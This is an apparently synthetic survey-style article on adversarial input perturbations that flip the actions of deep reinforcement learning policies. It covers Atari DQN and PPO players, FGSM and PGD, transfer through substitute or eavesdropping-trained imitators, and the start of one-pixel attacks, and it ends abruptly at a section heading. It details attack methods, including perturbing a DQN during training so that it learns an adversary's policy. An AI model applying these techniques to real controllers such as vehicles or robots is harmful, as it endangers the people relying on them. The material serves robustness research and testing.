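# Flipping a reinforcement learning policy's action with small input changes, without access to its parameters

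## What it means to flip a policy's action, and what an attacker may know

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, and after every step receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. This training produces a policy, a function that takes in what the program observes at one moment and returns an action, or a score for every possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network.

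Neural networks are sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in their input. Szegedy and colleagues showed this for image classifiers in 2014, using changes too faint for a person to see. Behzadan and Munir showed in 2017 that game-playing policies have the same weakness, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) recount in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

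These attacks change only the policy's input, not the game or the robot. The change is called a perturbation, and it flips the action when it makes the policy pick a different one. The policy under attack, called the victim policy, has finished training, so its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) stay fixed during the attack, and the attacker has often never seen them.

### From four grey frames to an action

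The deep Q-network (DQN) is a good first example. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, using little more than the screen and the score. Their program converts each 210 × 160 colour frame to greyscale, shrinks and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels, and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame doesn't show enough of what is happening. This stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers is the observation, the policy's input at one time step. Several Atari papers call it the state, which can be confusing because the game emulator also has an internal state that the network never receives.

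The network outputs between 4 and 18 numbers, one for each action the game allows. Each is an estimate of a Q-value, which is the reward the program can expect from here on if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. (The total reward over an episode, such as one game, is called the return.) In the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network returns six Q-values for a game with six actions, and the program takes the action with the largest Q-value unless it is making a random move to explore.

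Other training methods produce policies that output probabilities instead of Q-values. The softmax function converts Q-values into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each Q-value and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. Softmax keeps the actions in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. If two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.92, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48, which shrinks the gap from 0.08 to 0.04. The margin is the score of the chosen action minus the score of the best alternative. With either kind of score, the action flips when the margin falls below zero.

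### The smallest perturbation

Write *s* for the observation and δ for the perturbation. The minimal perturbation problem is then:

*Find the smallest δ such that the highest-scoring action at s + δ differs from the highest-scoring action at s.*

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) poses this problem for image classifiers, which also pick the highest of several scores. It defines a classifier's robustness at an input as the size of the smallest δ that changes the label. The same definition applies at each time step to a policy with a finite list of actions.

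Schott and colleagues also give a second form of the problem, in which the attacker fixes a budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and changes the policy's output as much as possible within it. A flip within a budget of 0.01 shows that the smallest perturbation that flips the action is no larger than 0.01. But a large change in the output may not flip the action. If a policy's three actions have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a perturbation that moves them to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 changes the output a lot without flipping the action, while one that moves them to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25 flips the action with only a slight change in the output. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, therefore maximise the probability of the best alternative minus the probability of the original action. This is the margin with its sign reversed, and they prove that a positive value guarantees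 a flip.

So far "smallest" has no definite meaning. Four measures of size are common:

- the number of inputs changed, by whatever amount (written L0)
- the summed change, adding up the absolute change to every input (L1)
- the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2)
- the largest single change, the amount by which the most altered input moved (L∞)

Which one matters depends on the attacker's aims. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, point out that an attacker may want to alter every input by a tiny amount or alter only a few inputs. Their policies take brightness values from 0 to 1 as input. One step of a 256-level grey scale is about 0.004 in these units, so a change of 0.001 per input disappears when a program converts the image back to 256 levels.

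Budgets in different measures aren't directly comparable, so Huang and colleagues relate them through a perturbation that changes every one of *d* inputs by ε. Its size is ε as a largest single change, ε√d as a Euclidean length, and εd as a summed change. For a DQN with 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, these are 0.001, 0.168 and 28.2. A summed change of 28.2 is invisible when spread evenly across the inputs, but can turn 28 black pixels white when concentrated.

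### A case with an exact answer

If the margin changed linearly with the input, the problem could be solved by hand. Suppose a policy has two actions and three inputs, and at some observation its margin is 0.08 and the gradient of the margin is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1). Each number in the gradient is the change in the margin when the corresponding input rises by 1. To flip the action, the attacker has to lower the margin by 0.08.

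To keep the largest single change small, an attacker moves all three inputs by the same amount *t*, each in the direction that lowers the margin. The margin falls by 0.5*t* + 0.2*t* + 0.1*t* = 0.8*t* and reaches zero at *t* = 0.10. To keep the summed change small, the attacker lowers only the first input, which has the largest effect per unit, by 0.16. To keep the Euclidean length small, the attacker moves directly down the gradient, whose length is √(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.548, so the margin of 0.08 reaches zero after a change of length 0.08 / 0.548 ≈ 0.146.

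| Perturbation | Inputs changed | Summed change | Euclidean length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 3 | 0.30 | 0.173 | **0.10** |
| (−0.133, 0.053, −0.027) | 3 | 0.213 | **0.146** | 0.133 |
| (−0.16, 0, 0) | **1** | **0.16** | 0.16 | 0.16 |

All three perturbations bring the two actions to a tie, and each is the smallest by at least one measure of size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule that the smallest perturbation producing a tie has a size equal to the margin divided by the size of the gradient. How the gradient is measured depends on how the perturbation is measured. If the perturbation's size is its largest single change, the gradient's size is the sum of its absolute entries. If the perturbation's size is the sum of its absolute changes, the gradient's size is its largest absolute entry. If the perturbation is measured by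 Euclidean length, so is the gradient. Because a tie does not yet flip the action, in their experiments they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to move past the tie.

The choice of measure matters far more with 28,224 inputs than with three. If every entry in the gradient of an Atari policy's margin had an absolute size of 0.001, the entries would sum to 28.2. Changing each pixel by 0.003, less than one grey level, would then be enough to eliminate a margin of 0.08. Changing a single pixel would not, because it would have to move by 80 on a scale that ends at 1. Real gradients are far less even, and a network whose margin depends heavily on a few pixels can be attacked through those pixels alone.

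When there are more than two actions, the runner-up may not be the easiest to reach. In the example, a third action might trail the chosen one by 0.12, with a gradient of (1.0, −0.6, 0.4) for that gap. The absolute values of the entries sum to 2.0, so this action can draw level without any input changing by more than 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the runner-up. An attacker therefore has to compute the distance to every alternative and choose the shortest.

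### Why a deep network has no such formula

A DQN is built from rectifier units (ReLUs), which pass a positive number on and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is linear. Singla and Feizi (2019) use this fact in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. Around each input there is a region with flat boundaries, inside which the linear formula holds. Outside that region the gradient is different. If the nearest flip lies there, the formula applied at *s* gives the wrong distance, and computing the true one means solving a non-convex problem, where a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best.

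The problem is also hard in the formal sense. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, recall that checking whether any perturbation within a given size changes a ReLU network's decision is NP-complete. No efficient exact method can therefore exist for networks in general unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. They add that, on the same condition, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln *n* of the true minimum for the summed change, where *n* is the number of neurons. They also report that an exact method took a few hours to process one input to a network with 5 input values and 300 hidden neurons. The hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular policy may be easier, but an exact method can't be expected to be practical for 28,224 input values.

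Attackers therefore use approximations. DeepFool applies the linear formula at the current input, takes the step, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the decision changes. Its inventors say that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Neither is a gradient-sign perturbation, which moves every input by the same fixed amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. Huang and colleagues explain that such crude steps work as often as they do because the linear pieces of trained networks are often surprisingly large.

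A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that flips the action. If a perturbation of size 0.05 flips it, the minimum is at most 0.05 and may be far less. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared attacks on a small network for handwritten digits. Perturbations from DeepFool averaged 0.20 of the length of the image, and those from the gradient-sign method averaged 1.0, so anyone who had run only the second method would have overestimated the network's robustness at least fivefold. Part of that gap arises because the comparison uses Euclidean length, which the gradient-sign method does not try to keep small, and gives that method one step size for the whole dataset. A failed attack gives no lower bound on the minimum, which requires a proof. The size below which a proof rules out every flip is called the certified radius.

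### What the attacker has to work with

How an attacker goes about reducing the margin depends on what they can find out about it.

- The weights. The attacker computes the margin and its gradient exactly, with one pass forward and one pass backward through the network. This is white-box access.
- Action scores. The attacker submits an observation of their own choosing, which is one query, and gets back the probability or value of every action. They can compute the margin but not its gradient, which they must estimate or do without.
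- Actions only. A query returns "left" and nothing else. A perturbation that has cut the margin from 0.08 to 0.001 looks exactly like one that has done nothing.
- The training environment without queries. The attacker cannot ask the victim policy anything, but can train a substitute policy on the same task, compute perturbations for that, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim.
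- Recordings only. The attacker has logs of what the policy received and did. They choose no inputs and run no environment, so whatever they build has to come out of the logs.

Papers use the term "black-box" for any of these except the first. Huang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the training environment but not the victim's weights. In the easier of their two variants, the attacker also knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture. Qu and colleagues use it for an attacker who can make queries that return probabilities. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), the attacker has a replica of the environment and can also observe the real policy's responses and rewards. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Pan and colleagues sort attacks by whether they need the architecture, the weights or queries.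 An attack through a substitute needs none of the three, but they note that it does need the original training environment. If that is a company's private simulator, it may be the hardest thing to get.

The levels of access also can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. An attacker with the weights can compute the scores, and one with the scores can read off the action. But an attacker with the simulator and no queries may be better or worse off than one who can query the policy but has never seen the simulator, depending on how well perturbations transfer and how many queries the second attacker can make. According to Schott and colleagues, a query-based attack usually needs hundreds to thousands of queries for each perturbed observation, with or without scores. An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second, so Xiao and colleagues classify attacks that estimate a new gradient for every frame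 as too slow to run in real time.

### Any other action, or a particular one

An untargeted attack succeeds when the policy takes any action other than its original one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the policy takes the action the attacker picked beforehand. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) uses a targeted formulation, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's work on images, to find the smallest input change that makes a given action, different from the policy's original best, rank highest.

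A targeted flip never needs a smaller perturbation than an untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, and it can need a much larger one. In the example with three actions, an untargeted flip needs a perturbation whose largest single change is just over 0.06, which puts the third action on top. If the attacker wants the runner-up instead, the perturbation that lowers the chosen action's score most efficiently raises the third action's score even faster, so the attacker must also keep the third action from winning. The smallest perturbation that does both is (−0.20, 0, 0.20), which is more than three times as large.

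### A flip is not yet a loss

Attackers usually want the policy to do badly, but flipping its action doesn't guarantee that. Qu and colleagues argue roughly that if the original action was optimal, a different one leads to a lower total reward. But two actions can be equally good, as when the ball in Pong is still far away and there is plenty of time to move the paddle back. A trained policy also sometimes chooses a poor action, and a flip may happen to replace it with a better one.

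A small margin makes an action easier to flip, but it can also mean that the flip does little harm. If a DQN's Q-values were accurate, a margin of 0.08 would mean that taking the second-best action once, and playing well afterwards, lowers expected discounted reward by 0.08. The loss can be larger if the attacker strikes at every step, so that the policy never gets to play well afterwards, or aims for an action with a very low value. Return can also fall without a flip in the sense used here. Some policies sample their actions, and a perturbation that lowers the best action's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves it the most likely choice but makes the policy choose something else 45% of the time.

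Schott and colleagues therefore distinguish attacks that maximise the immediate change in the policy's decision from attacks that minimise reward over the whole episode or pursue some other goal, such as crashing a vehicle. An experiment that measures only how often actions flip does not show how much reward was lost or whether the attacker achieved such a goal.

The attacker must also be able to change the policy's input, and knowing the weights does not help with that. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put malicious software in the program that processes camera images or renders the simulation, or interfere with a wireless link between a robot and the computer that controls it. They mark none of the observation attacks in their taxonomy as physically feasible, that is, possible to carry out by changing objects in the world. The arithmetic above assumes that the attacker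 can edit the 28,224 numbers directly, while a change to the Atari screen itself would first have to survive the shrinking and cropping. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* assumes that every perturbation the attacker attempts gets through, and assigns a fixed penalty to each time step disturbed.

An attacker with full control of the input might not bother with small perturbations, since they could simply feed the policy a screen from a minute earlier. Keeping the change small makes sense if a person or a detector is watching the input. Small changes are also useful for testing policies, because a policy that changes its action under a tiny perturbation may also do so when a lens is dirty or a sensor is noisy.

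## Atari players attacked through a substitute policy

An attacker who can neither see the victim policy's weights nor query it can compute perturbations on a substitute policy trained on the same game and hope they also change the victim's actions. Huang and colleagues tried this on Atari games in 2017, in what they describe as the first study of such attacks on trained policies. The attack works only if the two separately trained policies are sensitive to the same changes, and later experiments have found mixed results on how often they are.

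### The fast gradient sign method

Huang and colleagues computed their perturbations with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had devised for image classifiers. It starts from a linear function *g*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, the sum of every input *x*ᵢ times its weight *w*ᵢ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise *g* and may change each input by at most ε. Changing input *i* by ηᵢ adds *w*ᵢηᵢ to the output, whatever happens to the other inputs, so the attacker can settle each input separately. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative:

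η = ε · sign(*w*)

This raises *g* by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

A policy network is not linear and has several outputs, so the attacker needs a single number to raise and a linear approximation to it. Huang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss *J* = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the action that the policy ranks highest. The loss rises as that probability falls. An image classifier's loss would use the true label, but a game frame has no label, so they assume that the policy's own first choice is the right one. Putting the gradient of *J* at the current observation in place of *w* gives

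η = ε · sign(∇*J*)

which takes one pass forward and one pass backward through the network.

In the three-action example from the previous section, the chosen action leads the runner-up by 0.08 and a third action by 0.12, and the gradients of these leads are (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (1.0, −0.6, 0.4). The gradient of *J* is a weighted sum of the two with their signs reversed, where the weights are the probabilities of the two alternatives. The two gradients have the same sign for each input, so FGSM moves the inputs by (−ε, +ε, −ε) whatever the weights. With ε = 0.05, the leads shrink to 0.04 and 0.02 and the action stays the same. With ε = 0.07, the chosen action leads the runner-up by 0.024, but the third action is ahead of it by 0.02. If the signs had disagreed, FGSM might not have taken the shortest route to either alternative.

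The loss is computed from action probabilities, which a DQN doesn't output. A DQN policy always chooses the action with the largest Q-value. Nudging a pixel changes the Q-values slightly but almost never changes which is largest, so the policy's choice stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for nearly every input and gives the attacker no direction to move in. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues apply softmax to the Q-values before computing *J*. In the earlier example with Q-values of 1.00 and 0.92, lowering the first by 0.01 now lowers its action's probability from 0.520 to 0.517. They use the softmax only to compute the perturbation. During play, the victim still takes the action with the largest Q-value.

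Huang and colleagues derive one version of the method for each of three measures of size, with the budgets matched as in the previous section:

- For the largest single change, every input moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.
- For Euclidean length, the perturbation is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. Inputs with a larger effect move further.
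- For the summed change, the attacker ranks the inputs by the absolute size of their gradient and drives the top ones to full black or full white until the total budget of ε*d* runs out.

In one Pong frame, the summed-change version of the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in smaller steps. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to Atari policies in this form:

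*s*ₖ = Proj(*s*ₖ₋₁ + α · sign(∇*J*(*s*ₖ₋₁)))

The attacker starts from the clean observation, takes a step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. "Proj" is a projection that moves any input changed by more than ε back to the edge of its allowed range. Yu and Sun take ten steps of ε/10, so no input can change by more than ε and the projection has no effect, though it would with larger steps. Recomputing the gradient lets PGD account for changes in the gradient along the way, but takes ten times as much computation as FGSM. It also fits the perturbation more closely to the network that supplied the gradients, which may not be the victim.

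### What a change of 0.001 did to the return

Huang and colleagues trained policies for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The last two train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. TRPO limits how far each update can shift the policy, and A3C learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. All three algorithms used the same network architecture.

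They trained five policies for each pairing of game and algorithm, starting from different random weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best, though some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one that qualified. Each reported result is the average return over ten episodes played under attack.

The first attacks used full knowledge of the victim's weights. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more. Rounding to 256 grey levels erases a change that small, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the program has rescaled them. At the same ε, the attack that limits the summed change across all pixels did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a great deal. In Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, particularly to the attack that limits the largest change to any single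 pixel. However, each pairing of game and algorithm had at most three policies, so differences between algorithms may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

### Attacking without the weights

They then attacked the policies without access to their weights, in the two variants from the previous section. In the easier one, which they call transferability across policies, the substitute is another policy trained with the same algorithm from different random starting weights. In the harder one, transferability across algorithms, the substitute is trained with a different algorithm, so the attacker might compute perturbations on a TRPO policy to use against a DQN. They tested every combination of substitute and victim among the policies they had kept.

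Attacks lowered the return less when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed from the victim's own weights lowered the return the most, followed by those from another policy trained the same way, then those from a policy trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even this last kind lowered the return significantly, especially at larger values of ε.

Perturbations with a limited summed change were an exception. For most pairings of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well when computed from a substitute trained with a different algorithm as when computed from the victim itself. This may be because they can change what the picture shows, as the fake ball did, and any policy that has learned to follow the ball may follow a fake one. An even change of 0.001 instead relies on thousands of small weights, which differ from one trained network to the next.

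Even in the harder setting, the attacker could run the victim's training environment, and the substitute policy had the same architecture as the victim's and received frames processed in the same way. Several groups tried to attack policies without some of these advantages.

### Copying a DQN while it learns

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN that was still training. Their attacker needs to know the DQN's input format, its reward function and roughly how often it updates the copy of its weights used to set training targets, but not its architecture. The attacker can alter pixels but not the score.

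Before the victim starts learning, the attacker trains an adversarial policy that earns reward when the victim would lose it. Once the victim starts, the attacker trains a replica DQN on the same observations. At each step, the attacker finds the action the adversarial policy would take next, uses the replica to compute a perturbation that makes this action rank highest, and shows the victim the altered frame. A DQN estimates the value of its last move partly from the largest Q-value for the next frame. Changing which action looks best in that frame therefore teaches the victim the wrong values, and over time its policy drifts towards the adversarial policy.

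The experiment used a customised version of Pong with three actions. An undisturbed DQN needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time against a simple computer opponent. The attacked DQN soon fell behind and kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

Behzadan and Munir also measured transfer separately. At intervals during training, they drew 100 observations from the DQN's memory and used the network's weights to compute perturbations with FGSM and with the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which changes only the inputs that matter most for a chosen output. More than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected a second network, which had a similar architecture and had learned from the first network's memory. An attacker with a less similar replica should expect a lower figure.

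### Learning from overheard play

Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the attacker's access to the training environment. The attacker can still alter the victim's input but otherwise only eavesdrops. They give the example of a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server, which sends back actions on a separate channel. Encryption might hide some of this traffic, so they consider attackers who overhear observations alone, observations with rewards, observations with actions, or all three.

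The attacker uses whatever data they overhear to train a proxy, a network that learns a task related to the victim's. A proxy trained on observations alone predicts the next frame, one trained with rewards predicts how much reward is still to come, and one trained with actions, which Inkawhich and colleagues call an imitator, predicts which action the victim will take. The attacker then computes FGSM-style perturbations that increase the proxy's error. A frame predictor has completely different outputs from a policy, but it has to detect many of the same objects to predict where the paddle will be in the next frame. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a perturbation can transfer whenever the two networks' gradients have a similar shape over the input, even if their outputs have nothing in common.

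They noticed that small amounts of uniform random noise significantly lowered the returns of ordinary Atari policies. When a computed perturbation lowered returns in earlier experiments, the way it was computed might therefore have mattered little. So they trained their victim policies with random noise to harden them, and attacked only these policies.

The victims were policies trained to play Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, using either DQN or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later method that also limits the size of each update. The imitator used a smaller architecture than the victims. It trained on sets of 100,000 recorded observations and actions, going through each set 30 times in batches of 64 before moving on to a fresh one, for up to 2.5 million iterations. If an iteration means one batch, that makes about 53 sets, or 5.3 million recorded moves. A policy that acts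 on every fourth frame of a 60-frames-a-second game makes 15 moves a second, so the attacker would have to record the victim's play for about four days.

They attacked at every step with five perturbation budgets and averaged the return over ten episodes. For comparison, they also attacked through a full substitute, which had the victim's architecture and was trained in the victim's environment. The imitator did about as much damage as the full substitute in all four games. The reward predictor generally needed larger perturbations to do the same damage. The frame predictor was weaker still, except in Breakout, where nothing moves unpredictably and the policy's action can be inferred from the next frame.

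Inkawhich and colleagues tried repeating their gradient step with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. This PGD-like attack did not improve on the single step. They suspect that repetition fits the perturbation too closely to the proxy.

An attacker who can eavesdrop on everything can also choose when to attack. Inkawhich and colleagues predicted the next frame for every possible action, estimated the future reward from each, and perturbed the input only when the estimates differed widely. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as using a full substitute to time the attack.

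Their results suggest that a large enough set of recordings can replace the simulator. The later paper *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) attacks robot controllers using a substitute trained on demonstrations of safe behaviour.

### Predicting the next ten moves

The imitator predicts one action from one observation. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, built a model that predicts up to ten future actions. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, training algorithm or settings and can't access the training environment. The attacker has only recordings of the victim playing with its random exploration switched off.

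The model is a sequence-to-sequence network, a type developed for translation. It has separate branches for past observations, past actions and the current observation, and it adds their outputs to predict future actions. The amount of history it needs varies by game, so Zhao and colleagues tried lengths of up to 50 steps, trained a model with each length for 1% of the full training time, and kept the most accurate. They recorded 500 episodes per game, trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest.

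| Game | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

These figures are for DQN victims. Cartpole is a pole-balancing task with only four input numbers. In Pong, two steps of history were enough to predict the next move.

Zhao and colleagues use the model to compute an FGSM or PGD perturbation. They add it only to the current frame, because an attacker can't alter frames that the victim has already stored. On Cartpole, these perturbations flipped the victim's action more often than random noise of the same Euclidean length did. But they didn't lower the score much more than noise did in any of the three games.

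One likely reason is that many flipped actions don't lower the victim's score. Zhao and colleagues also found that the outcome varied widely with when the attack began. Their model was trained only on the victim's normal play. Once an attack pushed the victim into unfamiliar situations, the model appeared to predict its actions less well, and the attack weakened.

Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier work for not using random noise as the baseline. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that random noise would have matched Huang and colleagues' result. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Pong policies failed when the perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 0.8, and Space Invaders policies failed only at 4.0 or more. Spread evenly over one 84 × 84 frame, a length of 0.8 changes each pixel by about 0.0095, nearly ten times the 0.001 that often halved returns in Huang and colleagues'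 2017 experiments. Noise may do plenty of harm at the larger size but very little at the smaller one. Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks on hardened policies are better evidence that computed perturbations have effects that noise doesn't.

Because their model could predict ten moves ahead, Zhao and colleagues could try a delayed flip, which they call a time-bomb attack. The attacker perturbs one frame and leaves all later frames clean, aiming to change an action several steps later. The perturbation alters the policy's first move, which leads to a different game situation and so to a different later action. They trained the prediction model on a DQN and used the resulting perturbations against policies trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN. They averaged success over 20 runs. With a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the attack worked better on A2C than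 on Rainbow and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With budgets above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time against every policy in every game.

These perturbations are large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 is plainly visible, and one of 0.7 can turn dark grey almost white. Changing an action ten steps later is also easier than choosing the new action. Any disturbance may make the game look different by then, and the policy will often act differently even if the attacker doesn't use the prediction model. The experiment shows that one altered frame can have delayed effects. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could use one to crash a truck at a chosen moment, which is the kind of use Zhao and colleagues have in mind.

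### When perturbations fail to transfer

Yu and Sun tested transfer under harder conditions, attacking A3C policies with perturbations computed on substitutes with different network architectures. They also attacked using the victim's own weights, to measure directly how much of the attack's effect was lost in transfer. The table shows average returns over ten trials, with ε at 0.001 for Pong, 0.0003 for Breakout and 0.005 for Chopper Command.

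| Attack | Pong | Breakout | Chopper Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.62 | 345.83 | 3,260 |
| FGSM, victim's weights | −20.70 | 55.30 | 850 |
| PGD, victim's weights | −20.40 | 58.30 | 540 |
| FGSM, substitute | 20.58 | 142.40 | 2,390 |
| PGD, substitute | 20.90 | 80.10 | 2,540 |
| Generated images | −12.07 | 38.23 | 1,766.7 |

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, FGSM took the victim from near-certain victory to near-total defeat when it had the victim's weights, but had no effect through a substitute. Tripling ε to 0.003 lowered the victim's score only to 19.50. In Breakout, the same methods kept much of their effect through a substitute. PGD transferred better than FGSM in Breakout and slightly worse in the other two games, so repeating the gradient step does not consistently help. The table deserves some caution because it also gives a score of −22.00 for a variant of FGSM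 with added random noise, which is lower than Pong allows.

The bottom row is Yu and Sun's own method, which learns directly from the victim instead of relying on transfer. It trains an attacking policy whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, the attacking policy compresses the clean frame into a short list of numbers and adds a perturbation to that list. A second network, the generator, turns the result back into a full frame. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated frames from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce frames that could pass as part of the game. Further penalties keep the new frame close to the original and push the victim towards the action it ranks lowest. The changes in the resulting images cluster around the paddle and the ball. Yu and Sun call these images natural based on pictures and average pixel differences, but they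 did not ask people to spot the altered frames.

The method needs no weights and no substitute, but over 800,000 training steps the attacker has to learn which action the victim ranks lowest in the clean frame, which action it takes in the altered one, and how much reward it then receives. When Yu and Sun dropped the term that uses the lowest-ranked action, the attack had no effect, and the victim's return in Pong rose by 32.6 points, to about 20.5. Their comparison is therefore between an attacker who may query the victim at every step and attackers who may not query it at all. An attacker with that much access could also estimate the victim's gradient from its outputs. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) produces its altered frames with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, and reports stronger results than PGD with a budget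 of 1/255 against a PPO policy playing Pong.

Opinions on transfer still differ. In October 2025, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) said that an attack on one policy network transfers easily to a different one trained on the same task. The paper was summarizing earlier research, and it left testing the transfer of its own attack to future work. A survey from the same month, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes transfer between algorithms as a sign that the vulnerability is widespread.

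*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) found that attacks through a substitute were weaker than attacks using the victim's weights. It tested both on four Breakout policies, trained with DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO, which scored between 356 and 427 when not attacked. FGSM with the victim's weights reduced the scores to between 34 and 41, about a tenth of normal. Through a substitute, it reduced them to between 118 and 130, roughly a third of normal, and results varied more from run to run. He and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between the substitute's gradients and the way the victim makes decisions, and to perturbations that overfit to the substitute.

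Some attacks lost much less of their effectiveness when they used a substitute. He and colleagues trained Yu and Sun's generator against a substitute instead of the victim, and its frames still held all four policies to between 41 and 48 points. Their own attack uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to compute each perturbation taking into account earlier frames, actions and perturbations. It reduced scores to between 6 and 8 points when it had the victim's weights, and to between 20 and 28 when it used a substitute. These results all come from Breakout, where perturbations had also transferred well for Yu and Sun, so they don't show whether the newer attacks would work in Pong, where FGSM and PGD had failed.

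## Atari players misled by a single pixel

An attacker who can query the victim policy doesn't need a substitute for it. In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu and colleagues gave their attacker score access, meaning each query returned the probability of every action, and studied how little the attacker had to change. The attacker alters a few pixels, or only one in the extreme case, and leaves many frames unchanged.

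One-pixel attacks began with image classifiers. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) trace them to work by Su and colleagues from October 2017. The size of a perturbation in these attacks is the number of inputs changed (L0), a measure that also suits board games, where an attacker can add only whole stones. According to Morshed and colleagues, classifiers are more vulnerable when the image has a low resolution or the network has few layers, because each pixel then has more influence. Both conditions hold for a typical Atari policy, whose network has only a few layers and takes grey frames of 84 × 84 pixels as input.

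### Measuring how close a failed attempt came

An attacker who works by trial needs a number that tells them which failed perturbations came closest to working. Qu and colleagues use the margin with its sign reversed:

*f*(δ) = (highest score of any other action at *s* + δ) − (score of the original action at *s* + δ)

A positive value of *f*(δ) means that the policy's action has flipped. If *a* is the original action and *f*(δ) is above zero, some other action *b* has a higher score than *a* at *s* + δ. The policy takes the action with the highest score, so it no longer takes *a*. The converse also holds, apart from ties, because a negative *f*(δ) means that *a* scores higher than every alternative and the policy still takes it.

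The proof assumes nothing about the inside of the network. It works for both Q-values and softmax probabilities, which rank the actions in the same order. It assumes that the policy always takes its top action. If the policy samples its actions instead, a positive *f* means only that *a* is no longer the most likely choice.

Other objectives can steer a search in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy scores three actions at (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), and the attacker has tried three perturbations. The table compares the perturbations by how far they moved the scores, by the cross-entropy loss from the previous section (−ln *p*, where *p* is the original action's probability), and by *f*.

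| Scores after the perturbation | Distance moved (Euclidean) | Cross-entropy loss | *f* | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | **0.635** | 0.05 | −0.92 | No |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.222 | **1.08** | −0.01 | No |
| (0.41, 0.44, 0.15) | 0.057 | 0.89 | **+0.03** | Yes |

Only *f* ranks the successful perturbation first. Maximising the distance would favour the first perturbation, which makes the policy's original action more probable. Maximising the loss would favour the second, which lowers the original action's probability but spreads the difference so evenly across the other actions that none becomes more probable than the original.

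### Breeding better pixels

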